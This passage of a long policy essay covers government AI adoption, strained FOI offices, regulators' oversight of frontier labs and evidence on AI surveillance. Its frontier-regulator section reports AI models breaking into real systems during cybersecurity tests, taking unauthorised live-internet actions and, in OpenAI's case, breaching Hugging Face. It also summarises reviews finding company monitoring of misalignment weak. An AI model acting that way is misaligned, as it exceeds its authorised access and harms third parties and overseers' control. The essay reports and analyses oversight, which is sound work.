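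DOGE also planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. If officials spent one hour on each of the 200,000, the review would occupy 100 people for a year. Without that many reviewers, the software's recommendation would often become the final decision in practice.

In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) conclude that DOGE had produced few savings and few successful examples of automation. They also complain that for months it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE, and that the administration ignored transparency rules and fired the independent inspectors general who investigate agencies. Schneier and Sanders are strong critics of DOGE, and their essay does not measure how often its tools were wrong, but Brookings later made a related criticism, arguing that DOGE may have made AI adoption harder. Schneier and Sanders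 would have preferred something like Canada's approach, which requires a detailed public disclosure for each use of AI.

### Caputo's case for inspectable agencies

Caputo argues that AI could ease a long-standing trade-off in government between capability and accountability. Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public cannot follow what the experts do. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted this during a Supreme Court case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

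Because overseers could not judge the substance of decisions, they began to check whether agencies had followed the right procedures. The procedures accumulated until they too became hard to understand. Caputo gives the example of the limit on fine particles in the air. A recent change to that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

Caputo thinks government needs more "scrutability", by which he means how well outsiders can understand what it does. AI could provide this by making complicated records much easier to examine. A legislator's staff could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how different ones would change it. A claimant could ask why the agency refused her claim and what further evidence would help. Caputo expects the greatest benefit in routine decisions about individuals. He thinks AI should not settle disputes about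 values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for cleaner air, because a political choice could then look like a technical result.

An agency that uses AI also has to let outsiders inspect the AI, and Caputo makes three proposals for this:

| Proposal | What the agency must do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model and System Dossier | Record the system's purpose, data, error rates for different groups, tests, changes and responsible officials | Gives courts and challengers something to examine |
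| Material-model-change trigger | Update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects when a new version decides cases differently | Stops an agency from changing a rule by changing its software |
| Deference to audit | Submit the system to independent checks against set standards | Courts presume that the technical parts of the decision are reasonable unless someone shows a specific flaw |

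Bovens and Zouridis made similar recommendations in 2002. They wanted parliaments to supervise the software that applies the law, and agencies to publish their decision rules. They also wanted hardship clauses, which would let officials depart from a rule when it produced an unjust result. Caputo mainly adds an incentive for agencies to test their systems well, since this would make their decisions easier to defend in court.

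### How the proposals would have worked

A dossier would probably have exposed MiDAS, because no agency could easily publish an error rate of 93% and keep using the system. It might have done less about Robodebt, because officials who ignored legal advice could have left the awkward facts out of a dossier, and several bodies examined the scheme without stopping it. A dossier protects people only if someone outside the agency reads it and has the power to act.

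The trigger would not have affected Robodebt's central mistake, which was in the original formula rather than a later change to it. It would be more useful for AI models, which suppliers update often. But agencies could evade a badly designed trigger. If an agency had to give notice only when an update changed the approval rate by more than three percentage points, it could make four updates that each lowered the rate by two points without giving notice. It would then refuse 80,000 more claims per million. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since the last notice. The agency's contract would also have to require the supplier to report every update.

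How well deference to audits works depends on what the auditors test. Robodebt's software would have passed an audit that checked only whether it divided by 26 correctly. To find the problem, auditors would have had to compare its results with real payslips and the law. Courts can also defer too much, as the Dutch court did for years. Caputo limits the presumption to technical matters, so judges could still have ruled that Robodebt's averaging was not a lawful way to prove a debt.

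Rare errors are harder to detect. If a system wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand, an auditor who checks 300 claims at random has about a 74% chance of finding no mistakes, even though 1,000 people in every million are losing money they are owed. A claimant who must then show a specific flaw has only her own case as evidence. She would have a better chance if the agency had to let her representatives test the system on many cases like hers.

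Caputo concedes that the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what government does. He thinks costs can grow that slowly because checking work is generally cheaper than producing it, and an agency can reuse an audit method across many systems. Pahlka's account of federal security rules gives a reason for doubt. Officials turned a list of options into a list of requirements, and they could easily do the same with a dossier.

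### Fewer experts and less independence

The United States is adopting AI while weakening some of the institutions that would have to check it. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. The administration has also cut agency staff and made it easier to dismiss some career officials.

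Caputo interprets the Court's decision as an attempt to make government easier to understand, because voters now know that the president is responsible for what these agencies do. But they can know this without knowing whether a fraud model works. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that the agencies' powers still exist and now belong to the president. Voters can judge a president only once every four years, and their one vote has to cover everything the president has done.

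Caputo's proposals rely partly on auditors inside agencies and on inspectors general, and a president who dislikes their findings may be able to replace them. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a safer choice for politically sensitive systems, though Caputo says it would need more technical staff. Outside auditors also depend on what insiders are willing to write down, and officials whom the president can dismiss at will have more reason not to record problems. In the Dutch case, a memo by the lawyer who advised compensating parents in 2017 later helped to show what the tax authority had known.

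## Whether regulators can keep up with AI companies and AI-assisted applicants

Checking an AI system takes time and expertise, and many agencies are short of both. Their staff have to answer people who now use AI to write to them. Regulators also have to oversee companies that know far more about their own models than any official does.

### Requests for public records

Freedom of information laws let people request records from public bodies. Agencies count these requests every year, so the totals are a good place to look for the surge in paperwork that AI might cause.

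American federal agencies received a record 1.7 million freedom of information requests in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. David Cuillier of the University of Florida concluded that AI had written some or all of the text in at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026. Before 2025 the share was close to zero. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, reports a British poll in which about 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI tool suggested it.

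These requests can also take longer to answer. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and ran the poll, published guidance on them in October 2026. Officials told the ICO that AI-written requests tend to be long and repetitive and to ask for more. Some cite legal cases that don't exist. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that these requests are usually still valid, so the agency must answer them. Courts have more protection because a judge can punish a lawyer who files invented precedents, as happened in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

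AI is clearly changing how people write FOIA requests, but the American totals do not show that it has greatly increased the number. CJR's *Too many FOIA requests too little transparency* reports that federal requests nearly doubled in five years to 1.5 million in 2024, or about 14% growth a year. They grew by about 13% in 2025. Many people may have used AI to write requests they would have sent anyway. The total for 2026 could look different, since AI-written requests were still new in 2025.

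Staff cuts probably lengthened the queues more than AI did. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, 25 large agencies lost 16% of their full-time records staff and their backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If requests to those agencies also rose by 13%, each remaining employee had about 35% more requests to handle. The extra requests alone would have increased the number per employee by 13%, and the staff cuts alone by 19%.

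The Department of Education is an extreme case. One of its records teams had eight employees in January 2025 and later had none, according to beSpacific's *Trump's Education Department Leaves Mountain of Public Records Requests Unaddressed*. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026) reports that the department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request in the 2025 fiscal year.

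It is also unclear whether AI is the cause in Britain. A director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told members of parliament that he could not definitively blame AI for a huge rise in complaints. Scottish Legal News' *Surge in FOI appeals prompts warning* reports that freedom of information requests to Scottish public bodies rose by 13% in a record year and that appeals also surged. Appeals need more attention than most requests, so a regulator could fall behind even if the agencies it oversees keep up.

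### Companies that send requests in bulk

The largest increases in records requests may come from companies that sell the information they obtain. Start-ups collect purchasing records from thousands of agencies and use AI to tell other businesses which agencies might buy their products. The start-ups SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. If each request took an official one hour, SmartProcure's alone would occupy about 100 full-time staff. In Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, the clerk who receives these requests also handles the budget and tax disputes. He told MIT Technology Review that answering them felt like unpaid research at taxpayers' expense.

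Some American states have responded by making requests easier to refuse. *A Request Too Far* (Cuillier, 2025), a presentation to a federal advisory committee, lists fees, caps, bans on anonymous requests and bans on AI among the less favourable ways to reduce the burden. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who struggle to write official letters. Charging companies that send thousands of requests seems fairer, as long as individuals do not have to pay.

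Words + Numbers' *Freedom of Information in the news* (2026) suggests that agencies could also publish more records without waiting for a request. This would work well for purchasing records, because many companies want the same documents, but it wouldn't help a parent who wants to know how a school handled a complaint. Public bodies that stop answering requests may face action from regulators. In one week of December 2026, the British regulator took enforcement action against a council over its backlog and reprimanded another public body for "suspending" someone's right to make requests.

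### Agencies' own use of AI

Agencies are starting to use AI to answer public records requests as well. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, reports that the Interior and Justice departments use AI tools to black out material they may lawfully withhold, and that Customs and Border Protection is buying one from Google. The tools could save staff a great deal of reading. But requesters cannot see what was blacked out, so an agency might not hear about it if the software removed too much. Officials could check by redacting a random sample of files themselves and comparing the results.

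People trying to find out how agencies use AI depend on the same overloaded offices. In June 2026 the American advocacy group Student Defense sued the Department of Education over five unanswered requests for information about the department's use of AI in writing regulations and in its student aid ombudsman's office (Student Defense, 2026).

Government use of AI has grown since Vaintrob described the adoption gap in early 2025. Vaintrob reported then that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and that public-sector professionals said they used AI less than most Americans did. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. Caputo reports that the federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses.

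Agencies are adopting AI, but the inventory cannot show whether they are catching up with business, because companies don't publish a comparable list. A fairer comparison would look at similar work, such as how long a benefits agency and a private insurer each take to decide a disability claim, before and after adopting AI. The gap is probably widest between regulators and frontier AI companies, which can use their newest models before anyone else.

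### What regulators need to know about frontier models

A regulator can learn a lot about a released model by testing it, but such tests do not show what the company's unreleased models can do, how staff use them, whether the company's monitoring works, or what has already gone wrong. The company holds most of this information. Requiring disclosure is only a partial solution. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can mandate transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

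Sometimes an AI company is also unaware of problems with its own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous uses, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while gathering records requested by METR, an outside evaluator, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident.

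Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and no further incidents of similar severity turned up. At one transcript a minute, about 85 people would have needed a full year to review the flagged transcripts. A regulator that wanted to repeat the search would therefore need its own AI, ideally a model from a different company.

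### Government testers

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both started with little money by the industry's standards. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the American institute test major models before and after release.

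AISI has had access that ordinary customers do not get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. This is the right way to learn what a model could do if someone got around the safeguards, but it is risky. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in August 2026 it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Government testers therefore need secure facilities and engineers who can run such tests safely, as well as the company's permission.

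### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some of the most detailed outside assessments have come from METR, a non-profit with no legal powers. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Later that year, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

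Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

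The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led some readers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who relied on the public version would therefore probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined AI that speeds up AI research. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Here too the public and private versions gave different impressions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its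 central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two.

METR gained better access during the autumn, but Anthropic also withheld more of what METR learned:

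| Assessment | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Study of research speed, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic reasonably wants to keep the evidence METR saw in November from competitors, but this means companies may have the best excuse to withhold the evidence regulators need most. A government inspector could ease this conflict by reading the evidence in confidence and reporting to legislators who are also bound to secrecy, as happens with military secrets.

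The access behind the November study is new. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access"). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

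*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges thinks METR also has too few people, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. METR has published unwelcome findings, so its social ties have evidently not silenced it. Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is the most serious objection, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who can also order it to fix any problems found.

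### The dismissals at OpenAI

Information can also reach outsiders through employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts, which the Associated Press set out in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI describes a "breach of trust". It says that an investigation found the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged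 open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a rule while raising a valid concern. Whoever is right, the dispute may leave other researchers unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and the cautious choice is then to say less. A law could reduce this uncertainty by listing what employees may always disclose to a regulator, such as test results and serious incidents, regardless of their contracts.

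### What the law lets governments do

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the American government block a frontier model only if the government convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

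The court test would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also require the government to prove a danger using evidence that the company holds. METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report and still could not be sure that they would have noticed a higher risk. A government in their position could probably not have shown a court that a catastrophe was imminent, even if one was. To address this, a bill could require the company to show that its model is safe once a regulator has raised a specific, serious doubt.

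The same bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. States matter because they are already acting. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim yet. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents that no voluntary agreement would have given it. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after the harm is done.

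The European Union has a much broader law, the AI Act, but has postponed part of it. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits. The extra time may help regulators and companies prepare, but agencies can meanwhile install systems that they will later have to change. The delay affects frontier companies less because their general-purpose models come under a different part of the Act.

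### Whether few public failures mean safe systems

Capable bureaucracies may be keeping AI failures out of sight, so a government that sees few reported failures can't assume its regulators are coping. Niu calls this danger the "Chancellor Trap", after ministers in imperial China who controlled what the emperor read.

Niu's statistical evidence for this is thin. The data comprise 80 yearly observations from ten rich democracies. Niu compared a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1, with whether a public database recorded any AI incident in a country that year. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. With only ten countries, the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1.

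A second test gave a similar result but used only six countries, because it had to exclude those with incidents every year and those with none. The United Nations also publishes its index only every second year, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would. Among countries with recorded incidents, better online services did not predict fewer incidents per person.

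Niu presents the study as a plausibility check and accepts that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that capable states have safer systems. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal are better evidence that harm can build up for years in a highly digital state. But both eventually became public, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain hidden.

### How to tell whether regulators are catching up

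For records requests and benefit claims, an agency is catching up if people wait less for a correct answer while requests per employee rise. An office can also shorten its queue by refusing more people, so researchers should count how many refusals are overturned on appeal, and allow for the possibility that AI has made appeals easier to win.

One useful measure of whether regulators are keeping up with frontier companies is the delay between a company's first internal use of a new model and a government tester's first access to it. If companies use each model for three months before a tester sees it, the tester is always three months behind, and that delay matters more as AI research speeds up. Another measure is how often companies postpone a release or change a safeguard because of a regulator's findings. If this has never happened, there may have been no problems to find, or the regulator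 may have been unable to detect them.

A regulator could also estimate how many flaws its inspectors miss. Suppose a company's security team, with the regulator's agreement, hides ten known flaws in the company's records and monitoring systems, and the inspectors find six. If they also find 12 real flaws, and real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, there are probably about 20 real flaws (12 / 0.6), and the inspectors have missed eight. Real flaws may well be harder to find, in which case they have missed more. If the share of planted flaws they found held steady or rose as the models became more capable, that would be much better evidence of competence than a year without scandals.

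## Whether AI surveillance strengthens rulers

AI makes it much cheaper for governments to watch their citizens, as well as the companies they regulate. It is harder to establish whether this also keeps rulers in power. Most of the careful evidence comes from China, where local authorities acquired digital surveillance at different times, so researchers could compare places with and without it. Their data end by 2021, so they cover databases, cameras and facial recognition, but not the language models that can now read people's messages.

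### From informants to alerts

Close surveillance used to require a huge number of people. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. Together, employees and informants made up between one in 27 and one in eight people.

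China's Golden Shield Project shows how software can do some of this work. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes a local police platform that held every resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, along with a list of people the police considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards and checked them against the platform's records. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone with a complaint against officials) booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

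None of that requires AI, but facial recognition can identify people who have not shown a card, and a language model can search messages by meaning, while older software searched for keywords. In 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

A government that uses AI surveillance still needs people to stop a petitioner, guards to detain them, and usually some kind of legal process. Software also misses a conversation in a kitchen if nobody there has a phone, so the government needs an informant to learn about it. China has kept its human watchers. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

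### Databases, cameras and political prisoners

Xu starts from the problem that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so dictators cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. One solution is to spend on welfare and public services for everyone, so that the dissatisfied do not join the opponents. If surveillance identifies the opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

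To test this, Xu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in counties with and without the new system. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The first phase of the Golden Shield was complete in about 40 prefectures by 2005, and later in the other 280. Counties in the early prefectures then spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have otherwise. A second method, which allows for the possibility that past repression led to early adoption, gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

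The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. On average, each of these counties had 0.095 more recorded political prisoners a year, compared with a mean of 0.13 across all counties. The increase is proportionally large, but across 660 counties it comes to only about 63 more recorded detentions a year. The records come from a US congressional commission that relies on human rights groups, and they surely miss many cases.

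Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties that had the first-phase system. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so that spending cannot explain all of it. If Xu is right, surveillance made the state better able to coerce people and gave it less reason to provide services.

Oddly, the counties with cameras also produced about a tenth less cotton and oil crops. Xu attributes this to weaker government support for farming, but those counties may have been moving out of agriculture faster than the others. If so, that shift may also have caused some of the other differences between the two groups.

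### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of AI itself, examines whether unrest in China led the police to buy AI, and whether the AI then reduced unrest. It combines 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, about 28,000 of them between public security agencies and facial recognition firms.

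Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led to more purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Thunderstorms affect whether people gather but should not directly affect police demand for the software. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

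Whether AI reduces protests is harder to measure because the police buy more of it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would have produced eight extra incidents would produce about six. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, presumably because nobody could watch all the footage.

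AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that well-run prefectures just happened to have both more technology and less unrest. Past unrest did not explain the result either.

The estimate is imprecise, and in the basic version its range of uncertainty runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Prefectures with more AI and cameras also had somewhat more unrest in average weather, probably because unrest led them to buy the equipment. The study is therefore evidence that facial recognition dampens flare-ups, but not that heavily watched places are calm. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

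Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Xu's finding that surveillance raised security spending can also be true, because the two studies cover different periods and technologies, and a department can spend more while hiring fewer people. The early databases gave officers more people to stop, while facial recognition probably replaced some patrols.

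Xu points out that a large security service can itself threaten a dictator, so replacing some of its staff with software may reduce the risk of a coup as well as the wage bill.

### What the companies gain

Surveillance contracts also helped the companies that won them. When firms received their first police contract after local unrest, they produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

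Data seems to be part of the reason. Facial recognition firms need many pictures of the same faces from different angles, and police cameras provide them. To separate this benefit from the money and connections that any government contract brings, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared two groups of firms. The first group's first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person, and the second group's came from one with few. Over three years, the first group released about two more commercial products than the second (20.2% of their earlier output) and about three more government products (51.9%).

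The firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded to begin with. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more plausible that the data caused the difference. The number of products is weak evidence of their quality, though.

The Chinese government and the firms therefore strengthened each other. A firm that grows by analysing police footage has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the police.

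### Selling surveillance abroad

Other governments can buy surveillance AI that China's police helped to develop. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Many governments could afford such deals. The median Chinese deal cost $22.5 million and the median deal from other countries cost only slightly less, though the value was known for only about 5% of deals.

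China's sales of surveillance AI were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies, unlike its sales of other advanced technologies or American sales of surveillance AI. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country became roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Mature democracies did not buy more after unrest.

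It is less clear that the purchases kept anyone in power. Elections became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both have happened because governments decided to tighten control. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest.

Beraja and colleagues also found that only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. This is only weak evidence, because if the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

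### What a ruler still may not know

Surveillance may frighten people into hiding their opinions more carefully, which would leave the ruler with worse information. In Xu's data, counties with cameras no longer had more political prisoners than other counties by 2017, possibly because dissidents had learned to avoid detection. The police may instead have already arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, and Xu could not tell which explanation was correct.

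A hypothetical city has a million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. The police have a system that flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Half of those organisers start hiding | 450 | 9,990 | 4% |
| They hide, but a language model clears nine in ten of the others | 450 | 999 | 31% |

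In the first row, the police would have to investigate about 12 people for every organiser they found. They could instead detain everyone on the list, but Xu cites research showing that indiscriminate repression tends to provoke a backlash. The last row shows why language models could matter so much to a police state. If the models screened each person's file before an officer had to read it, the police would have a far more useful list, even though the screening would remove half of the organisers from it.

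People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch one another, but that this effect fades as they learn what they can get away with. Obedience also doesn't imply support. Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, found that Chinese citizens thought worse of the government's digital practices once they knew how repressive these were. Rulers therefore have a reason to keep surveillance quiet, but surveillance can't deter people who don't know about it.

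Local officials can use a surveillance system for their own purposes. A county leader's career in China depends partly on local stability, so the leader gains from an alert that helps stop a petitioner before she reaches Beijing. If she was going to report a corrupt official, the central government may not find out. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which restricted their movement. Many of the customers wanted to protest about frozen savings. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials, but less conspicuous abuses probably go unnoticed.

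AI also gives citizens new tools. Singh and Reuel suggest that generative AI could help people in repressive countries get around propaganda and find uncensored information. Surveillance might even help them organise. In Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance frightens citizens because they expect a well-informed government to repress more, but it can also give them an opportunity to coordinate if they have access to public information. This is a theoretical possibility, and in the Chinese data, facial recognition seems to have discouraged protest on average.

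A ruler who buys surveillance technology comes to depend on the seller. China used networking equipment from the American company Cisco in its Golden Shield surveillance system, and Chinese political prisoners later sued Cisco over it. China now has its own suppliers, but most of the countries that buy from them do not. A foreign supplier could stop updating the software or pass data to its own government. A supplier could also refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance of Americans. But only three of the 23 American companies in the export data had announced limits on surveillance sales, so a government refused by one company can usually find another.

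These objections are reasons to expect a smaller effect, but they don't eliminate it. A ruler may be able to prevent a protest by arresting a few hundred organisers, even if everyone else is lying about their opinions.

### Police and immigration agencies in democracies

Democracies also use a great deal of surveillance technology. In the export data, mature democracies bought an average of 18 systems each, about twice as many as other countries, partly because they are richer.

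Lawsuits have sometimes limited police use of facial recognition. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition matched his driving licence photograph to blurry footage from a shop. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using the technology.

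Police have also started to use language models for paperwork. Since 2024 the American company Axon has sold Draft One, which writes the first draft of an officer's report from body-camera audio. This saves typing, but a court may rely on the report as a record of what the officer remembers. A California law passed in 2025 requires police to disclose when they use AI to write a report and to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed.

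Immigration agencies use AI for decisions closer to those that worry critics of surveillance. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to find student visa holders whose social media accounts appeared to support Hamas or other groups it lists as terrorist, and to cancel their visas. The next month, Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it choose whom to deport. Foreigners cannot vote and have fewer ways to challenge a decision, so the usual checks on government protect them least. Students who could lose their visas over a post may well stop posting, even if no official ever reads their accounts.

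### How far the Chinese findings apply elsewhere

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that lack large resource revenues and want to prevent mass protest. In such a country, the police can detain someone for planning a demonstration, and no independent judge will order a release. The government can also cut welfare because it has identified its opponents, without losing an election over it. Where courts and elections work, the same cameras would probably do much less to keep a leader in office. This is consistent with the fact that purchases by mature democracies did not surge after unrest.

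But courts and voters can check only the surveillance they know about. Xu notes that Congress curtailed the collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed secret surveillance programmes. Without the leak, the change might have come much later or not at all.

Countries with elections but weak courts are probably in more danger, and a ruler there may not need sophisticated technology. In 2004 the Venezuelan government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove him from office, and distributed them throughout the bureaucracy in a simple searchable program. Xu cites research that found the signers then earned 5% less and were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. They had chosen to sign, but a government with a language model could compile a similar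 list from what people write online, including people who never meant to declare their opposition.

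## Confrontations between governments and technology companies

Two American companies have recently refused to let a military use their technology for mass surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers, and the unit looked for another supplier. Five months later Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The companies probably fared so differently mainly because Microsoft was dealing with a foreign government and Anthropic with its own.

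### The contract and the two forbidden uses

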